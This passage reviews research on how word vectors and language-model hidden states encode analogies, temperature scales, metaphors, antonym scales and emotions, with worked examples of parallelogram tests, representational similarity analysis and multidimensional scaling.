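The models' advantage over people disappears when only the most frequent answer to each problem counts. No model then did significantly better than people, and Gemma-3-27B and the smaller Qwen3 did slightly worse. The most frequent answers made up 85 percent of the models' output but only 64 percent of people's, so people scored lower overall mainly because they gave a wider range of infrequent, weaker answers. Part of this difference is an artifact of the settings for the four open models, which cut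 off the least likely words at each step and so removed some of the infrequent answers.

### Finding candidates and ranking them

To see which rule best predicted the answers, Liu and colleagues again ranked all 2.2 million words in GloVe by the three rules. The table shows how many of the answers each rule placed in the top 0.1 percent:

| Rule | Language models' answers | People's answers |
|---|---|---|
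| Parallelogram | 86% | 78% |
| Closeness to C | 89% | 84% |
| Nearest-neighbour rule | 85% | 80% |

All three rules fit the models' answers better than the people's. Closeness to C fits best in both columns, as in the 2020 study, but its lead over the parallelogram is smaller for the models.

The top 0.1 percent still contains about 2,200 words, so this is a generous standard. The parallelogram's top-ranked word matched only 4.8 percent of the people's answers and 6.3 percent of the models'. The question words may partly explain these low figures, since Liu and colleagues don't mention removing them from the ranking.

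The order of the rules reverses when the task is to predict ratings. For each problem, Liu and colleagues calculated how much better the models' answers were rated than the people's, and looked for what predicted the difference. They report standardised coefficients, so a coefficient of 0.2 means that when the predictor rises by one standard deviation, the outcome tends to rise by 0.2 standard deviations, with the other predictors held constant.

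The coefficient was 0.205 for the parallelogram and −0.097 for closeness to C, so the models' advantage was smaller where their answers were closer to C. The nearest-neighbour rule did not predict the models' advantage. The models also did better where they used rarer words (−0.192 for word frequency), but the parallelogram still mattered after allowing for this. The results were similar when Liu and colleagues kept only the most frequent answers (0.189 for the parallelogram and −0.141 for closeness to C).

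These findings are compatible because predicting an answer and predicting its rating are different problems. Nearly every answer that people or models write is related to C, so closeness to C works well for narrowing 2.2 million words down to a few thousand. But the raters saw only these proposed answers, so differences in their ratings depend more on how well each answer fits the relation. An answer can even be too close to C, since a near-synonym of C rarely fits the relation.

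For example, in the analogy "diary is to person as crown is to what?", "king" and "monarch" both obviously go with "crown". The raters scored "king", the best human answer, at 3.50 and "monarch" at 4.00.

Liu and colleagues also used a different scoring formula in each test. In the first, they ranked the vocabulary by closeness to B − A + C. In the second, they predicted ratings from the cosine between the two offsets, B − A and D − C. Levy and Goldberg had found that this cosine worked better when the candidates were already related, so the change probably improved the parallelogram's results in the second test.

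The parallelogram also predicts people's ratings only weakly. Across individual analogies, its correlation with the ratings was about 0.19, which accounts for roughly 4 percent of their variation. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because only eight to ten people rated each analogy. The ratings also have biases. For example, people rated "author" above "subject" as the answer to "diary is to person as biography is to what?", although a diary is about a person as well as written by one.

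### Good analogies without visible parallelograms

If language models produce analogies that fit the parallelogram, it is tempting to conclude that they produce them by completing parallelograms internally. Liu and colleagues tested this on the four open models. They took hidden states for the words from every fourth layer, computed the same direction score as in GloVe, and measured how well it predicted the human ratings:

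| Source of the vectors | Coefficient for predicting ratings |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.193 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.033 |

GloVe, from 2014, predicts the ratings at least twice as well as any model's hidden states. The models' figures combine all the sampled layers and come from words presented alone. Hidden states from words presented in the full analogy predict the ratings even less well.

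A language model's good analogies are not evidence that its hidden states form parallelograms. GloVe and language models both learn from text, so a language model's answers can fit patterns in GloVe regardless of how the model produces them.

The models may still represent the relations even when the parallelogram test doesn't detect them. People rate DeepSeek-V3.1's analogies slightly above human ones, so it must use the relation in some form. The test also has several weaknesses when applied to hidden states. Besides the familiar problems with isolated words and dominant dimensions, averaging over layers can hide a layer where the relation is clear. In a full analogy, the hidden state for D also contains information about A, B and C, while the one for A contains nothing about the words after it, so the two offsets differ for reasons unrelated to the analogy.

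Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, show how much a raw test can miss. They worked with Llama-2-7b, where earlier research had found attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that copy a word's meaning from one place in a text to another. Each head has a matrix V that reads from a hidden state and a matrix O that writes the result back, so the product OV extracts whatever the head passes on. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for 80 meaning-copying heads and multiplied each hidden state by the sum:

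x → (O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀)x

They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China ≈ Beijing. The right word was nearest to the result 47 percent of the time with raw hidden states and 80 percent of the time after the transformation. For capital cities, this arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself when it was given five examples and asked the same kind of question.

The search covered only the words in each task, so these percentages are much higher than a full-vocabulary search would give. They can still be compared fairly with each other, and the matrix comes from the model's own weights rather than from fitting to analogies. Because the transformation is linear, like Blair and colleagues' maps for stance, the relation must already have been in the hidden states, mixed with other information such as spelling. A different set of heads, which copy exact tokens, worked better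 for changes of form such as "code" to "coding".

A model can also learn to solve analogies by adding vectors. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small models on two sets of made-up items with matching relations. Given an item and a special symbol f, the model had to output the item's counterpart in the other set. After enough training, it could do this for pairs it had never seen. As it improved, the offset from an item to its counterpart became closer to parallel with the vector for f, so the model had learned, roughly, to add the vector for f to an item's vector to get its counterpart.

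Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same process in Gemma 2, a full-sized language model, by putting similar puzzles in the prompt. In the later layers, the hidden states of counterparts moved closer together as the right answer became more probable. This is weaker evidence, because two items can move closer without sharing an offset with other pairs. The researchers describe much of their evidence as correlational and call for experiments that alter the hidden states directly.

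Even a near-perfect parallelogram score may have little to do with meaning. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports 99.2 percent accuracy for models trained on short sequences of digits. One of its examples is

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩

If a model represents a sequence by adding a vector for each digit in its position, the parallelogram holds whatever the digits mean, as it did for the word-average baseline. The paper attributes its result to this kind of structure.

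### Training GloVe to form parallelograms

GloVe was not trained to form parallelograms. Liu and colleagues reasoned that if parallelograms make an analogy good, strengthening them should help GloVe predict answers and ratings. They collected 4,422 word pairs for 81 types of relation, most with a language model's help and the rest by hand, and combined pairs of the same type into 123,454 analogies. They removed any pair that appeared in the human or model answers. Then they learned a single transformation of all GloVe vectors that brought B − A + C closer to D.

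| Result for the parallelogram | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First guess matches a person's answer | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| First guess matches a model's answer | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Person's answer among first ten guesses | 22.4% | 29.9% |
| Model's answer among first ten guesses | 27.3% | 38.0% |
| Correlation of closeness to B − A + C with ratings | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The share of exact matches doubled, but closeness to C still gave a better average rank than the parallelogram. For people's answers, the average rank was 17,800 using closeness to C and 39,269 using the parallelogram.

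Liu and colleagues warn against relying on these averages, because a few very bad misses can dominate them. Suppose one rule ranks 99 of 100 answers tenth and the other one millionth, while a second rule ranks them all 5,000th. The first rule is far more useful, but its average rank is about 10,000, twice the second's. In their data, 1 percent of the answers accounted for half of the parallelogram's average rank for people and 80 percent for models.

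Counting how many answers each rule finds among its first guesses is more informative. Before the training, the parallelogram found more of the people's answers than closeness to C when the list was shorter than 33 words. After the training, it stayed ahead up to 93 words. For the models' answers, this limit rose from 80 words to 70,900. The parallelogram is therefore the better rule for the top of the list, even in the original GloVe, while closeness to C is better at avoiding very low rankings for the answers.

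Liu and colleagues call the fine-tuning their strongest evidence that people's judgments follow the geometry of relations rather than a peculiarity of GloVe. The improvement carries over to new word pairs. But most test problems use relations from the same classification as the training pairs, so the transformation may have learned these particular relations instead of something general about analogies. A language model also suggested most of the training pairs, which could help explain why the fit improved more for models' answers than for people's.

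Training on related pairs could also improve the predictions simply by bringing related words closer together. Repeating the training with the word pairs shuffled across relation types would separate the two effects, because the words in each pair would still be related but the analogies would no longer hold. If most of the gain remained, it would have little to do with parallelograms. The ratings give some reason for caution. Their correlation with closeness to B − A + C, which the training targeted, rose by 0.08. Their correlation with the direction score, which measures more directly whether two relations are parallel, rose only from 0.19 to 0.22.

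## Temperature scales and antonym scales inside language models

Icy water is to boiling water as 1 °C is to 100 °C. A parallelogram test of this analogy checks whether the offset between the two water words matches the offset between the two temperatures. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested for a looser match, in which the offsets among water words resemble one another in the same pattern as the offsets among temperatures, even if the two sets point in unrelated directions.

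### Eighteen water words and a thermometer

Cowley and colleagues worked mainly with gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, and built a vector for each concept from contrasting texts. For "snow", another language model answered each of 72 requests twice, once with snow in the scene and once without any mention of water. One request, for example, was to describe a bakery opening in the morning. The concept vector is the average hidden state over the texts with snow minus the average over the texts without, rescaled to length 1. For a temperature such as −20 °C, they contrasted sentences stating that reading with sentences in which the instrument gives no clear figure. The water texts contained no numeric temperatures, and the thermometer texts contained no water words.

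They then gave each of 18 water words a typical temperature and placed the words on three ladders. One runs from ice (−10 °C) to steam (105 °C), one covers precipitation such as hail and rain, and one describes water as icy, cold, cool, room-temperature, warm, hot or boiling. Subtracting the vector of a colder word from that of a warmer word on the same ladder gave 49 differences, which Cowley and colleagues call moves. Each move corresponds to a change in Celsius, such as from 1 to 100 °C for the move from icy to boiling water.

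Next, they computed the cosine distance between every pair of water moves, 1,176 distances in all, and did the same for the Celsius moves. The final score is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances, which is high when both sets rank the pairs in a similar order. For example, it is higher if the move from icy to boiling water is closer to the move from cold to hot than to the move from cool to warm, and the same is true of the corresponding Celsius moves.

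In layer 10 of the model's 26, the correlation was 0.62. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled which temperature belonged to which word, the correlation averaged 0.31, and at most one shuffle in 5,000 did as well as the real pairing. The real pairing beat the shuffled ones in all nine layers they tested, and the highest correlation was 0.65, in layer 5.

### Why shuffling does not bring the score to zero

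A shuffled average of 0.31 may look odd, since random labels should destroy any correspondence. The reason is that two moves with an endpoint in common resemble each other whatever the endpoint means. Suppose x, y and z are three unrelated concept vectors, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The moves from x to y and from x to z have the dot product

(y − x) · (z − x) = y·z − y·x − x·z + x·x = 1

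Both moves have length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/2. If one move ends where the other begins, as with x to y and y to z, the cosine is −1/2. Two moves with no endpoint in common have a cosine of 0.

Shuffling changes which temperature goes with which word, but not which moves share an endpoint. About 20 percent of the 1,176 pairs of moves share one, and these pairs tend to have unusually high or low values in both tables however the temperatures are assigned. When Cowley and colleagues compared the concept vectors themselves instead of the moves, this effect disappeared. The average correlation after shuffling was 0, and the real correlation for Celsius was 0.33.

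So 0.62 is evidence of a match only because it is well above 0.31. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the same caution applies to many measures of similarity between models. Earlier studies had reported that image models and text models become more alike as they grow. But some common measures give higher scores to longer vectors even when the vectors are unrelated, and picking the best match from many layers raises the score further. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling, the trend largely disappeared for measures of overall structure, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

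### The same pattern in different directions

The two tables agree, but water moves are almost perpendicular to their Celsius counterparts, with an average cosine of 0.07, so a parallelogram test would fail.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the move from cold to warm water is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the move from warm to hot is (0, 2, 0, 0), so the move from cold to hot is (1, 2, 0, 0). The matching Celsius moves are (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 2). The cosines between the three moves are 0, 0.45 and 0.89 in both domains, so their rank correlation is 1, yet every water move is at right angles to every Celsius move. Adding the cold-to-warm water move to the vector for the cold Celsius temperature increases its distance to the vector for the warm one from 1 to 1.41.

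The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman described this kind of match in 1970 and called it second-order isomorphism. The relations among representations correspond to the relations among the things they represent. Shepard and Chipman argued that a mental representation of a square has to be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of, say, a green flash, but it doesn't have to be square itself.

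Neuroscientists turned the idea into a standard method called representational similarity analysis. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe its three steps: record a pattern of activity for each item, tabulate the distances between all pairs of patterns, and correlate the table with one from another brain region, a computer model or people's judgments. Researchers therefore don't have to match neurons in one brain to neurons in another or to units in a model. Cowley and colleagues applied the method to moves between items instead of the items themselves, so that whatever two water words have in common cancels out.

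The method's flexibility also makes a positive result weaker than a parallelogram would be. If the offsets were parallel, a program could compute the vector for 100 °C from the other three. If only the pattern matched, the program would also need a mapping from directions in one domain to directions in the other.

### What the shuffled baseline leaves open

Shuffling destroys the order of the temperatures, so a better result than with shuffled temperatures doesn't show that temperature in particular is responsible. The way the numbers are written could also explain it. The Celsius values for the four coldest water words have a minus sign, the next four values have one digit, the next eight have two and the hottest two have three. Opitz and Michail found that spelling strongly affects how embedding models compare quantities, so it could matter here too.

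The Fahrenheit results make this less likely. Fifteen of the 18 words have positive two-digit values in Fahrenheit and the other three have three-digit values, so the written form carries much less information about the order. The correlation was again 0.62, with a shuffled average of 0.30.

The agreement may reflect ordered scales in general rather than temperature, and this explanation is harder to exclude. Water words run from one extreme to another, and so do numbers of any kind. Repeating the experiment with weights or prices would test this. If the moves among 1, 8, 55 and 100 kilograms matched the water moves equally well, the agreement would not be specific to temperature.

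The texts used to build the vectors could also contribute. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built similar vectors for mathematical concepts, such as groups and metric spaces, and found that closely related concepts had closer vectors. But vectors made from simple word statistics of the same texts did as well or better. After removing what the word statistics explained, Gangloff found no remaining relationship between how closely related the concepts were and how close their vectors were.

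This objection applies to only half of the temperature experiment. A scene with snow probably mentions winter coats and one with boiling water may mention a kettle, so word counts alone could put the water words in rough order. But the thermometer texts are fixed sentences that differ only in the number. In word counts, 35 and 36 would be unrelated words, so the order of the Celsius vectors must come from the model.

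### Metaphors and professions

Cowley and colleagues also applied their method to three familiar metaphors. In "argument is war", for example, "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede". In "ideas are food", "digest" corresponds to "comprehend". The third metaphor pairs words for size with words for importance, from "microscopic" and "trivial" to "colossal" and "momentous". The texts used every word literally, so "attack" meant an armed assault.

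They repeated all the tests with two larger models. The table shows in how many of the tested layers the real pairing was significantly better than the shuffled ones:

| Comparison | Gemma-2-2B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water words and Celsius | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Water words and Fahrenheit | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Size and importance | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
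| War and argument | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Food and ideas | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The evidence for the food metaphor in Gemma is weaker than its score suggests. Cowley and colleagues checked each concept vector by adding it to the model's hidden states and seeing whether the concept appeared in the output. The pair "swallow" and "accept" failed this check in layer 10, and the result for that layer was no longer significant once the pair was removed. The result for the war metaphor was much more robust to removing weak pairs.

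The method mostly failed on professions. Cowley and colleagues chose words for the same six roles in each of five professions, so that doctor, patient and clinic correspond to lawyer, client and law firm. In Gemma, only two of the ten pairs of professions, medicine with dentistry and law with teaching, did significantly better than their shuffled versions. Medicine and law had a correlation of 0.84, but about 15 percent of the shuffles did at least as well. With only six roles, 57 percent of the pairs of moves share an endpoint, so even wrong pairings score very high.

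Cowley and colleagues suggest that professions are too similar to one another for the method to isolate the roles. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and a test with only six roles has little statistical power.

Comparing directions worked better for the professions. For each set of analogies, this table gives the average cosine between matching moves in layer 10 of Gemma, and the value that 95 percent of shuffled pairings stayed below:

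| Analogy | Matching moves | Shuffled, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Size and importance | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| War and argument | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Food and ideas | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Professions, average of ten pairs | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All ten pairs of professions beat their own shuffled values on this measure. The step from doctor to patient is somewhat parallel to the step from lawyer to client. Fournier and colleagues found similarly weak but real regularities in static word vectors. Cowley and colleagues write that shared directions alone cannot reveal the relationships they studied, but their figures for the metaphors and professions show that directions do reveal them, though too weakly for the fourth corner of a parallelogram to fall near the right word.

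Cowley and colleagues also suggest that models arrange related domains similarly because this makes comparisons easier, but their experiment doesn't test this. They acknowledge that they measured patterns in the hidden states and did not show that the model uses them.

### Words on scales between opposites

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether a model uses the geometry. They compared the input token vectors of three Gemma 3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. The comparison covered 301 words and 28 scales.

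To find the direction for a scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or great and awful. They rescaled the difference between the vectors in each pair to length 1 and averaged the results:

d = (1/10) Σⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ) / ‖aⱼ − bⱼ‖

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the vectors for the two opposites in pair j. The method relies on the ten differences being roughly parallel, because differences in unrelated directions would mostly cancel out. A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its vector and d.

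These scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. With 301 words, chance would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.11. But such results don't require a large language model. *Semantic projection* (2018) applied the same idea to static word vectors and reported a median correlation of 0.47 across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, although the words and ratings were different. Measuring closeness to only one end of the scale lowered the median to 0.18 for ends such as "large, big, huge" and to 0 for ends such as "small, little, tiny", so most of the information was in the difference between the two ends.

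Some scales go together in people's ratings. For example, people who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind. In the 12-billion-parameter model, scales that go together in the survey tended to have directions with a higher cosine. Across all pairs of scales, the correlation between the strength of the relation in the survey and the cosine was 0.76. Whitening the vectors, which removes most of this overlap between directions, lowered the average correlation with the word ratings by about 20 percent. Ren and colleagues found similar harm from whitening in embedding models.

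### How many dimensions the scales need

Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that three dimensions capture much of the variation in ratings like these. They usually call these dimensions evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Kozlowski and colleagues looked for the same structure by computing the principal components of the words' scores on the 28 scales. The first three components accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the variance, depending on the model. If the scales were uncorrelated and had equal variance, three components would account for about 11 percent.

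The overlap is considerable, but it doesn't mean that the models represent meaning in three dimensions. About half of the variance lies outside these components, and Kozlowski and colleagues looked at three because of earlier research on people. The components also only partly match the human ones. The first clearly contrasts good with bad and the third is roughly activity, but the second runs from "plain" to "spicy" and has more to do with vividness than strength.

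In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) extended the analysis to hidden states in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models, using 360 words and 32 scales. The correlations with human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. They also computed the principal components of the scale directions themselves, so the result didn't depend on which words the survey included. Three components explained over 45 percent of the variance in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and over 33 percent in one with 70 billion. If the directions were perpendicular, three components would explain about 9 percent.

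### Moving "winter" towards "beautiful"

To test whether these directions affect a model's output, Kozlowski and colleagues changed the vector of one word and asked the model about that word. The prompt asked, for instance, whether the model associates "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and ended just before the answer. They recorded the probabilities of the two words and computed the share that went to "kind":

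p(kind) / [p(kind) + p(cruel)]

They averaged this over ten pairs of opposites and both orders of the options. Then they shifted the vector for "winter" by 0.35 times its length along a different scale, such as ugly–beautiful, rescaled the vector to its original length, and asked again. Any change in the answer about kindness is a side effect of making "winter" more beautiful.

The size of the side effect should depend on the angle between the two scales. Suppose "winter" starts at right angles to both. After the shift, its cosine with the beauty scale is 0.35/√(1 + 0.35²) = 0.33. If the beauty and kindness scales have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, the cosine of "winter" with the kindness scale rises from 0 to 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.10. If the scales are perpendicular, it stays at 0. These cosines follow from the geometry alone, and the experiment tests whether the model's answers change accordingly.

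In all three Gemma models, shifting a word along one scale changed the answers on another scale more when the two scales' directions had a higher cosine. In the smallest model, the answers on the most closely aligned scales changed by about 10 percentage points on average. These side effects were smaller in the two larger models but still clear.

Kozlowski and Boutyline got the same result by changing only the hidden states at the word being rated, such as "piano". They left the hidden states at the end of the prompt unchanged, so the change could affect the answer only through the model's own processing. Side effects were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was the effect on the intended scale.

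Moving a word's vector along one scale changed the model's answers on the other scales in the predicted direction, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two scales, so later layers must respond to where the vector lies. This is stronger evidence than the correlations with human ratings, which could be just as high if the model ignored these directions when answering.

It is less clear that the cosine between the scales causes the side effect. The model may have learned separately that beautiful things tend to be kind, in which case it would rate a more beautiful "winter" as kinder even if the two directions were perpendicular. Because the cosines follow human associations, both explanations predict much the same pattern. To tell them apart, a researcher could project the kindness direction out of the beauty direction, as Parupudi did with the leading directions of embeddings. If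 shifting "winter" along what remains still makes it kinder, the cosine isn't the whole explanation. There is some evidence that the cosine matters, since Kozlowski and colleagues note that Park and colleagues' version of whitening, which makes directions closer to perpendicular, reduces side effects.

### Side effects that cosines do not predict

Cosines predict side effects on a model's general behaviour much less well. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as being concise, thorough or open about uncertainty, in three language models. The researchers added the direction for one behaviour to the hidden states at every token, and another model scored the resulting texts on all 67. Between a third and a half of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect. The cosine between two directions explained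 at most 19 percent of the variation in these effects for behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best of several modified versions of the cosine explained 23 percent.

One reason is that side effects can depend on which of two behaviours the researcher changes. In Gemma-3-4B, making the model more thorough also made it more open about uncertainty, but making it more open about uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs like this. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects. Gangloff's vectors for mathematical concepts have the same limitation. They showed which concepts were close, but not which of two concepts included the other. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field.

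The word experiments tested something much narrower than Ong and colleagues did, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Kozlowski and colleagues moved one word and asked for a choice between two opposites that had helped to define the scale. Ong and colleagues changed the whole text, and a single tendency to write at greater or lesser length and detail accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in side effects. The cosine between two scales is a reasonable guide to side effects for a judgment about a single word, but for behaviour in longer texts a researcher has to measure the side effects or use a method that also models how the change spreads through later layers. Ong and colleagues' method of this kind correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases.

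## Maps of emotion made by multidimensional scaling

Kozlowski and colleagues had to name a scale, such as kind–cruel, before they could look for it in a model. Multidimensional scaling (MDS), which produced Rumelhart and Abrahamson's mammal map, needs only a table of distances. The researcher then looks for an order in the finished map.

Emotions suit this kind of test because psychologists already have a widely used map of them, with one axis for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and one for arousal (calm to excited). Researchers can compare a map made from a language model's vectors with people's scores on both axes. But multidimensional scaling can draw a two-dimensional map of any table of distances, and it is hard to tell from the plot alone how much of the table's information it keeps.

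### From distances to positions

Classical MDS, the oldest version, has four steps. Suppose these are the distances between four emotions:

| | Excited | Calm | Angry | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4.47 |
| Calm | 2 | 0 | 4.47 | 4 |
| Angry | 4 | 4.47 | 0 | 2 |
| Sad | 4.47 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The first step is to square the distances, which gives 4, 16 and 20. The second is to double-centre the table by replacing each squared distance d² with

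b = −½ (d² − row average − column average + overall average)

Every row and column here averages 10, so b is simply −½(d² − 10):

| | Excited | Calm | Angry | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| Calm | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| Angry | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| Sad | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) shows why this works. The squared distance between two items at positions x and y is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2(x · y). Double-centring removes the first two terms and leaves the dot product of the two positions, measured from the centre of the map.

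The third step is to find the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a nonzero list of numbers that is only scaled when multiplied by the table as a matrix, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. This table has the eigenvectors (½, ½, −½, −½), with eigenvalue 16, and (½, −½, ½, −½), with eigenvalue 4. The other two eigenvalues are 0.

The last step is to multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. That puts excited at (2, 1), calm at (2, −1), angry at (−2, 1) and sad at (−2, −1), and the distances between these points match the original table exactly. The first axis separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and the second separates excited and angry from calm and sad. Each axis's share of the total variation is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of the eigenvalues, which is 16/20, or 80 percent, for the first axis and 20 percent for the second. Rotating or flipping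 the map leaves all the distances unchanged, so it doesn't matter which emotions end up at the top or on the left.

### Cosine distances and negative eigenvalues

The cosine distances between vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees (0.5, 0.5 and 1.5) break the triangle inequality, so no map can reproduce them exactly. Classical MDS gives eigenvalues of 1.125, 0 and −0.208. The last axis has no real coordinates, because computing them requires the square root of a negative number, so it is usually dropped. The three items then lie on a line at −0.75, 0 and 0.75, and the neighbours are 0.75 apart instead of 0.5.

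The mistake here is squaring the cosine distance, which is already half the squared straight-line distance between vectors of length 1. Squaring it again exaggerates the large distances. If we enter the square roots of the cosine distances instead (0.71, 0.71 and 1.22), both remaining eigenvalues are positive and the three items form a triangle with exactly these side lengths.

### Non-metric MDS and stress

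Often only the order of the distances is reliable. A person who rates one pair of emotions 8 for difference and another pair 4 may not mean that the first pair is twice as far apart. Non-metric MDS, also called ordinal MDS, therefore tries to preserve only the order. It moves the points until the map distances rank the pairs in nearly the same order as the input.

Stress measures how far it falls short. Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022), in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, give the formula that Joseph Kruskal proposed in 1964:

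stress = √[ Σ(d̂ − d)² / Σd² ]

Here d is a distance on the map and d̂ is the distance the map should have had. In non-metric MDS, d̂ can take any values that keep the order of the input values, while in metric MDS it has to follow the input values more closely. If we set d̂ to the three cosine distances above, the line map has a stress of √(0.125/3.375) = 0.19. In non-metric MDS its stress is 0, because the outer pair is the furthest apart on the map, as it is in the input.

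Kruskal considered a stress of 0.20 poor, 0.10 fair and 0.05 good, but these labels mean little without further details, such as how the program may transform the input. Mair and colleagues map the same eight intelligence-test items and get a stress of 0.227 if the program may only rescale the input, 0.080 if it may also add a constant, and 0.015 if it only has to preserve the order of the input values.

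Stress also depends on the number of items. Borg (2020), in *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, scaled random numbers in two dimensions with non-metric MDS. The average stress was 0.190 for ten items, 0.298 for 20 and 0.396 for 100. A stress of 0.19 is therefore no better than chance for ten items but very good for 100. A map can also be accurate despite high stress. Borg took known maps of 20 points and added errors about as large as the variation in the distances. A metric version of MDS had a stress of 0.182 on these data, but its maps still correlated with the true ones at 0.921 on average.

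### How PCA and UMAP differ

Principal component analysis (PCA) plots the vectors along the directions in which they vary most. If the distances are straight-line distances between the same vectors, classical MDS and PCA produce the same map, except that axes may be flipped. Both methods mainly preserve large distances, because these contribute most of the variation.

UMAP, another popular method, links each item to its nearest neighbours and places linked items close together where possible. It can reveal clusters that would overlap in a PCA map, but the distance between far-apart clusters means little, and the axes have no meaning of their own. A claim that one axis represents valence is therefore hard to justify for UMAP, though it makes sense for PCA or classical MDS.

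### A map of items that are all equally far apart

Suppose n items all lie at the same distance d from one another. After double-centring, the table has (d²/2)(1 − 1/n) on the diagonal and −d²/(2n) everywhere else. Multiplying it by any list of numbers that add up to zero multiplies the list by d²/2. There are n − 1 independent lists of this kind, so the table has n − 1 equal eigenvalues, and two dimensions account for only

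2 / (n − 1)

of the total variation. For four items this is 67 percent, for ten it is 22 percent, and for 100 it is 2 percent.

Multidimensional scaling still draws a map when all the items are equally far apart. Since all the eigenvalues are equal, no pair of axes fits the distances better than another, and in real data tiny errors determine which pair the program uses. Some items will land side by side on the plot and others at opposite edges, although no pair is closer than any other. A viewer who knows what the items are can usually think of a reason why two neighbours belong together.

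Text embeddings are often nearly equal distances apart because a space with many dimensions has many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. For random directions in 768 dimensions, about 95 percent of the cosine distances lie between 0.93 and 1.07. Embeddings of texts on unrelated subjects can be almost as evenly spaced, so a map of 100 assorted texts may lose nearly all the information in the vectors.

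### Emotions in the hidden states of three models

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Choi and Weber used classical MDS to map emotions in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. They started with Reddit comments that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They asked each model to choose the right label from a shuffled list, kept the comments it labelled correctly, and averaged the hidden states over all tokens in each layer. Gemma was right about 19 percent of the time and Mistral 14 percent. They then dropped emotions with fewer than 100 correctly labelled comments, which left 20 categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

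The researchers measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a classifier could tell them apart. For each pair, they took an equal number of comments for each emotion, trained a logistic regression on 80 percent of the comments' hidden states, and tested it on the rest. If it classified 95 percent of the test comments correctly, the distance was 0.95.

Two emotions that the classifier can't distinguish at all would still be about 0.5 apart by this measure, because guessing is right half the time. The maximum distance is 1, and in Gemma the average accuracy was above 0.9 in every layer, so most pairs fall within a narrow range. The distances are also quite noisy. "Realization" had only 101 correct comments, which leaves about 40 test comments per pair, so a single error changes the distance by 0.025.

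The distances between emotions in Gemma are close to equal. Choi and Weber measure this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the eigenvalues. For n emotions, the ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one axis and n − 1 if it is spread evenly. For Gemma's 20 emotions, it was about 17 out of a maximum of 19. At that value, any two axes together can account for at most about 21 percent of the variation, compared with 11 percent if all the distances were equal. The ratio stayed high when they rescaled accuracy to run from 0 to 1.

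Choi and Weber acknowledge that the geometry is "diffuse" and say they are looking for axes that stand out from the noise. In 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, the first eigenvalue exceeded the second by significantly more than it did in shuffled tables. About two layers would be expected to do so by chance. This is stronger evidence for one prominent axis, which they take to be valence, than for two.

### Lining up the map with human scores

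On the maps for Gemma and Mistral, positive emotions such as joy and gratitude lie on one side, and negative ones such as anger and sadness on the other. To compare the maps with human ratings, Choi and Weber used ANEW, a list of words that people have scored for valence and arousal, which covers 17 of the 28 categories.

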